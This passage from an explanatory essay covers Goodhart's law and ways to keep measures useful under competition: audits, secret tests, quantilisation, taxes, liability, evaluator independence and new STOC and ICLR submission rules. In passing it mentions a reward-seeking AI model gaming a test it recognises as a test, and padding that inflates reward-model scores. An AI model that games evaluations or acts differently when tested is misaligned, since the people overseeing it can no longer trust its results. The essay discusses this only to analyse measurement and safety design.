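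The second reason is the most doubtful, given Killingsworth's results, although the comparisons between countries offer it some support. The third is a reason to prepare for slow growth and doesn't show that faster growth would be bad. O'Neill and colleagues also write that developing advanced AI in a growth-based economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. But developers train models on things like human approval and completed tasks, and don't reward them for raising GDP. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that the search for profit affects which systems developers build and how carefully they build them.

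Their main proposal is to replace optimising with *satisficing*, which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any of them to an extreme. They would use Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", which sets a floor for needs such as health and education and a ceiling for environmental damage. This should reduce optimisation pressure, because nobody gains by going far beyond a standard, but people would still have a reason to fake meeting one. New York's emissions test was also a minimum standard, and some garages passed cars that should have failed.

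Limits on physical resource use may be harder to game. If an AI answer takes half as much energy but people ask for three times as many, total energy use rises by half. A cap on data centres' total energy use would prevent this however efficient the models became. O'Neill and colleagues also want to turn the main AI laboratories into non-profits with collective ownership, and to favour specialised tools over AI agents that act by themselves. They suggest that very advanced AI might one day distribute goods by need instead of by price. But planners would have to measure need somehow, and people could game that measure as Soviet nail factories gamed their targets.

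Some people prefer guaranteed jobs to a universal basic income, partly because work gives people a sense of purpose. In data from 2013, the occupations most exposed to automation tended to be less satisfying. With estimates from 2023 for the same 417 occupations, the pattern had weakened or even reversed. GDP would not reflect the loss if a teacher or therapist gave up a job they loved and a machine produced as much.

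Supporters of growth can reply that people keep benefiting from higher incomes. Killingsworth told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, that the continued rise in happiness with income counts against the worry that "the economy isn't delivering what we truly want". *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* (2023) found that extra income helped most near the global poverty line, and still helped a little at much higher incomes. Post-growth economists mostly accept the case for growth in poor countries, since they object to growth as a goal in rich ones.

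*Effective accelerationism*, a movement popular in Silicon Valley, holds that everything good comes from growth and that free markets should guide technology. Studies of how happy people are at different incomes don't support this view, because they can't show that markets will protect people from the exhaust others produce.

The case for growth is convincing as long as most of the new income reaches people, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it will. Stopping growth wouldn't fully resolve their concern, since AI could replace workers even in an economy that wasn't growing.

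### What to watch for

GDP can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect it to rise. Reported life satisfaction may not settle it either, since people could be content while losing influence. Other observations would be more informative:

| Observation | Would support the worry | Would support the reassuring view |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Falls steadily as AI spreads | Stays near 60%, or income from ownership and taxes replaces it |
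| Household spending | Lags far behind GDP for many years | Keeps pace with GDP |
| Housing, food and energy | Become less affordable as AI firms expand | Become more affordable |
| Harmful measures | Last longer and cost more to correct | Get corrected sooner, with AI's help |
| Firms that keep people in charge | Lose business to firms that don't | Compete successfully |
| Governments that live on AI profits | Pay less attention to voters | Remain responsive |

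No single measure would be decisive. Household spending may lag behind GDP during an ordinary investment boom, and Chinese households have long received an unusually small share of GDP even as their living standards rose quickly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. These figures would give earlier warning than wages, because a firm can hand decisions to AI long before it dismisses its staff.

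## Ways to keep a measure useful under competition

If a regulator fined firms for letting AI make too many major decisions, managers might start approving decisions they had not read. The recorded number of AI decisions would fall, but people would have no more control than before. Changing a bad measure is usually the easiest remedy to arrange, but any replacement can fail in the same way, so it may also be necessary to reduce how hard people optimise the measure or change what rivals gain by optimising it.

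### Changing the measure

The simplest change is to add a second measure. Suppose Alder has 108 engineers, who can work on growth, accuracy or privacy, and the value of each kind of work is the square root of the number of people doing it. Alder assigns them to do as well as possible on whatever its investors measure:

| What investors measure | Growth | Accuracy | Privacy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
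| Weekly users | 108 | 0 | 0 | 10.4 |
| Weekly users and minutes of use | 108 | 0 | 0 | 10.4 |
| Weekly users and accuracy | 54 | 54 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Weekly users, accuracy and privacy | 36 | 36 | 36 | 18.0 |

Counting minutes of use as well as users achieves nothing, because growth work raises both numbers and neither reflects accuracy or privacy. Measuring users and accuracy recovers more than half of the lost value, but still nobody works on privacy. If Alder had started with 36 engineers on each task, investors who measured only users and accuracy would have made its product worse.

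Neth notes that machine-learning researchers also use sets of proxies, but that a set can still miss features nobody can measure. For example, an answer that scores too high on one reward model may not do so on five. But if all five were trained on feedback from people who like long answers, padding will inflate an answer's score on all of them.

Secret or frequently changed tests make it harder to score well by preparing for the test instead of the goal. Suppose a course has 100 topics and the exam covers ten. A pupil who knows which ten can study only those and score 100%. If the examiner draws ten topics at random on the day, the same pupil will score 10% on average and can raise that average only by learning more of the course. But new tests cost money, scores from different years are harder to compare, and outsiders can't check a test they can't see. Secrecy also may not stop a reward-seeking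 AI model from gaming a test if it can recognise that it is being tested.

Investors could also wait for an outcome closer to the goal, for example by holding back part of Alder's funding until they know how many users stayed for a year after the reminders stopped. This makes tricks that work only briefly less profitable. But a young firm may need the money sooner, and unrelated events during the year make the result noisier.

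An audit can check the goal directly in a small sample. Suppose an auditor phones 1,000 of Alder's 12 million weekly users, chosen at random, and asks whether the assistant gave them anything they valued. If nearly everyone answers honestly, about two-thirds will say yes, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is enough to show investors that the share is no longer four in five. Investors can keep using the weekly count and repeat the audit occasionally to see how far the count has drifted from the goal. Audits can detect any of the four kinds of Goodhart failure, but only if the people asked can judge what they received, which is doubtful for medical advice. The auditor must also have nothing to gain from the answer.

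### Optimising less hard

Weaker rewards reduce the temptation to game a measure, and Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that weak rewards can be the best policy when important work goes unmeasured. But people also put less effort into useful work that the measure does capture.

Investors could instead set a threshold, such as funding every firm with at least 10 million weekly users on the same terms. Alder and Birch both qualified before Alder sent any reminders, so Alder would gain nothing by sending them. But a firm with 9.9 million users would have a strong reason to find another 100,000 by any means. If investors can fund only one firm, they will probably choose the qualifier with the most users, which turns the threshold back into a ranking. Drawing lots among the qualifiers would avoid this, though the winner might not be the best firm.

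Quantilisation also limits optimisation, by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that MIRI announced in 2015. She illustrates the danger with an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A *quantiliser* would instead choose among ordinary actions, such as the trades a human trader might make.

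Picking from the top 1% makes each of those actions 100 times as likely as before and rules out all the others. In general, no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely. If C is a hidden cost that is never negative, then

average C with the quantiliser ≤ (average C of ordinary actions) / f.

This holds for any such cost, including one that nobody has thought of. For example, suppose Alder's engineers might propose any of 10,000 designs, with measured benefits spread evenly from $0 to $20 million. The benefits are real, but ten of the designs also do $100 million of harm that the measure misses. In the worst case, those ten also have the highest scores:

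| Alder picks at random from | Average measured benefit | Chance of a harmful design | Average hidden cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All designs | $10.0 million | 0.1% | $0.1 million | $9.9 million |
| Top 10% | $19.0 million | 1% | $1 million | $18.0 million |
| Top 1% | $19.9 million | 10% | $10 million | $9.9 million |
| Single best | $20.0 million | 100% | $100 million | −$80.0 million |

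Narrowing the choice from the top 10% to the top 1% adds $0.9 million in benefits that investors can see and $9 million in costs that they can't.

The guarantee covers only one decision. If Alder makes 100 separate decisions, each with a 1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is 63%. A quantiliser also helps little with tasks that ordinary actions almost never solve. If one action in a million works, f has to be about one in a million, and the guarantee then limits hidden harm only to a million times its ordinary average.

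AI developers already use a similar method called best-of-n sampling. It can make an answer at most n times as likely as it would otherwise be, so the guarantee weakens as n grows.

A quantiliser also handles the heavy-tailed case in which a KL penalty fails. If it picked from the top 1%, worthless answers that normally occur once in a billion would occur at most once in ten million, instead of 1% of the time as in the earlier example. The Rényi penalty that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 limits the same kind of increase. Their results are encouraging but don't show how well such limits would work in ordinary training.

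### Knowing when a measure has failed

People could also replace a proxy whenever it stops working. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a rule for this, which compares features by how much value a little more of each would add per unit of resources. Suppose Alder's assistant has a convenience of 4 and an accuracy of 2, as in the earlier example with a limit on 2^x + 2^y. A small gain in convenience then takes four times as many resources as the same gain in accuracy, because 2⁴ is four times 2². Alder should therefore shift resources towards accuracy. With more features, people following the rule repeatedly pick the most and least worthwhile ones to increase and shift resources from the least to the most worthwhile, holding the rest constant. Under the paper's assumptions, this eventually leads to the best state.

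Neth objects that the rule requires Alder to measure every feature and know how much each one matters, and if Alder could do that, it would hardly need a proxy.

He then considers a less demanding strategy, which he calls "chill optimization". Alder needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse. It optimises a proxy until things get worse, then stops and looks for a better one. Alder may never reach the best state this way, and even its first step could do harm, but it does not continue for long after the proxy has failed.

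The strategy depends on noticing the decline in time. On Alder's earlier path towards maximum convenience, the true value of its assistant peaked at 6.58. If Alder notices the first fall immediately, it can stop when the value is 6. If the signs take two more steps to appear, the value will have fallen to 4.25, with no accuracy left. Neth adds that the decline may have another cause. If users are worse off because of something Birch did, Alder could abandon a proxy that was still helping. He considers the strategy plausible for public policy, although laws or institutions may keep a policy going after people see that it is failing. For AI systems, the strategy also requires that people can still switch the system off.

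Neth is right that nobody can replace a proxy at exactly the right time without measuring the goal, but checking the goal occasionally takes much less work than measuring it for every decision. If Alder's auditor phoned 1,000 users every three months, a sharp fall in the share who found the assistant valuable would show up within about three months. The calls wouldn't help with harm that users can't see or that takes years to appear.

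### Changing what rivals compete for

Better measurement doesn't help managers who already know that reminders are useless but can't afford to stop sending them. In the earlier table of profits, each firm earned $2 million more by sending reminders, whatever the other did. Suppose the government imposes a $3 million annual tax on any firm that sends reminders. If Birch improves its accuracy, Alder now earns $9 million by sending reminders and $10 million by improving its own accuracy. If Birch sends reminders, Alder earns $5 million by sending them too and $6 million by improving its accuracy. Both firms therefore improve their accuracy, earn $10 million each and pay no tax.

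But the government has to define "reminder", and Alder may invent something equally annoying that the definition doesn't cover. Taxes work better for harms that are easy to measure, such as tonnes of a pollutant.

Liability doesn't require anyone to list the harmful actions in advance, because courts assess the damage afterwards. Suppose Alder could gain $2 million from something that does $5 million of harm to outsiders. If Alder always had to compensate them, it would lose $3 million. But if victims can prove their case only one time in five, Alder's expected bill is $1 million, and damages would have to exceed $10 million to deter it. Liability also works badly for disasters so large that the firm would go bankrupt before paying for them.

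Disclosure rules cost less, but they help only if the people making the choice care about the goal behind the measure. NHS patients did, but many New York drivers did not.

A common minimum standard stops rivals from gaining an advantage by doing less. A fish farmer who would never install a filter if no other farm did could reasonably vote for a law requiring every farm on the lake to have one. Governments can set such standards without the antitrust risk that rivals would face by agreeing on them among themselves.

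Someone also has to enforce the standard. New York set one for car emissions but let drivers choose who tested their cars. If the state assigned each car to a garage at random, a lenient garage would attract no extra customers. Drivers would lose some convenience, and garages would have less reason to offer good service. The results from New York's in-house test facilities, which had no customers to lose, suggest that random assignment could work. Similarly, AI developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign evaluators to models and pay them from the fund.

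Evaluators inside a firm can have a similar conflict of interest. Suppose Alder's head of safety testing owns $2 million of Alder's shares, and blocking an unsafe launch would cut the share price by 10%. Blocking it would cost that person $200,000. Paying a fixed salary instead of shares would remove this loss, but the evaluator might still fear dismissal or colleagues' anger, so a fixed-term contract and the right to report directly to the board would also help. These protections seem sensible, but there is little direct evidence of how they affect evaluators at AI companies.

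### Paper limits in computer science

Academic computer scientists are now trying several of these remedies at once. Organizers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference, worry that people can use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them. A good paper used to be reasonable evidence that its authors understood the subject, but STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that some authors may now be unable to answer basic questions about their own work.

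For its 2027 meeting, STOC limits each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video but may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. The limit reduces the reward for volume, and the video is a second measure that is harder to produce with AI alone.

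Submissions rose sharply despite the limit. STOC had received about 800 in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without the new rules. In early November its public list showed 1,665 papers. The final number may be lower, because the videos were due two weeks later and a paper without one counts as withdrawn. There might have been even more submissions without the limit, so the total can't show how well the limit worked. The total also doesn't measure the papers' quality, and STOC will not announce its decisions until 1 February 2027.

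A limit on papers per author does not prevent growth that comes from more authors. The machine-learning conference ICLR limits each author to 20 papers in 2027, but fewer than 0.2% of its authors had exceeded that number the year before. STOC reports that ICLR's submissions still rose from 20,000 to 60,000.

Another ICLR rule limits newcomers to one submission on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. Such papers made up about 20% of submissions in 2026. Those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee, though many were excellent. CVPR, a computer vision conference, has adopted a similar rule along with a limit of 25 papers per author. ICLR admits that its rule gives qualified researchers a reason to offer their names to papers they did not work on. If this becomes common, the rule will have created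 a Goodhart effect of its own by making author lists a less reliable record of who did the research.

The new rules have other drawbacks. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow worries that the limit of five could hurt students whose adviser works on many papers. Authors may also hold back early results now that submissions are public, and the videos may disadvantage non-native English speakers.

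Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, asks why STOC collects disclosures of AI use if they don't affect whether a paper gets in. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects authors to word their disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once anyone uses them to judge researchers. Both concerns are probably justified. Authors have little reason to lie while nothing depends on their disclosures, but then the disclosures are not much use for choosing between authors.

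The same pressures affect hiring. Fortnow repeats the saying "Deans can't read but they can count", and adds that computer scientists often count papers too. He recommends a statement from a group of theory faculty, who urge hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. The candidate would choose the works, and the committee would test how well the candidate understands them, for example by asking for an explanation at a blackboard.

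According to Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, German and Dutch funding agencies judge a researcher's record by a few selected publications, and every hiring committee she has served on asked for three papers. A new paper then helps an applicant only if it is better than their third-best one. Huiberts publishes about one paper a year and has found a stable job, so a researcher can succeed this way, but she doesn't compare herself with others who tried the same strategy and failed.

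Letting candidates submit only three papers doesn't remove the reward for writing more. Suppose the quality of each paper varies at random around the same average. Someone who writes three papers has to submit all of them, so their expected quality is average. Someone who writes 30 can submit the best three, which will on average be 1.7 standard deviations better. Writing that many used to leave less time for each paper and so lower its quality, but AI may reduce this effect. The limit still weakens the incentive, since a committee that counted papers would rate the second person ten times as highly. Testing whether candidates understand their papers does more than the limit to address AI-written work, although they need to master only the three they submit.

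*Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) urges institutions to change what they reward now, without waiting for others. A hiring committee is in a better position to do this than Alder or Birch, because it awards the job that candidates are competing for. But candidates apply to many departments and won't change how they work for just one. Fortnow also points out that departments tend to fill vacancies quickly because they might lose them the next year, which leaves little time to develop better ways of judging candidates. It is too early to know whether the three-paper proposal has changed who gets hired.

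### Keeping an imperfect measure

People often adopt measures because they don't trust unaided judgement, which can favour friends, famous names or familiar accents. A count of papers, for example, doesn't depend on the author's accent. Recommendation letters are a weak substitute for such measures because, as Fortnow explains, their writers tend to be as positive as they can without lying, and many letters now seem to be written by AI.

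STOC's new rules involve the same trade-off. Hiding authors' names helps protect unknown researchers from bias, but STOC has given this up so that authors have to stand behind their work. ICLR hides names during review and reveals them afterwards, even for rejected papers. This protects better against bias than STOC's rules do, but it means ICLR couldn't ask reviewers to watch the authors explain their papers.

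A measure can remain useful for choosing between people even after everyone games it. Suppose one candidate has written six good papers and another four. If both pad their lists by half, the counts rise to nine and six. The stronger candidate still has the higher count, while an interviewer who dislikes that candidate's accent might choose the other one. The count fails if only the weaker candidate pads heavily, say by adding six papers written mostly by AI. A committee that read a few papers from each list would have a good chance of noticing this, and could still use the counts to question an interviewer's preference.
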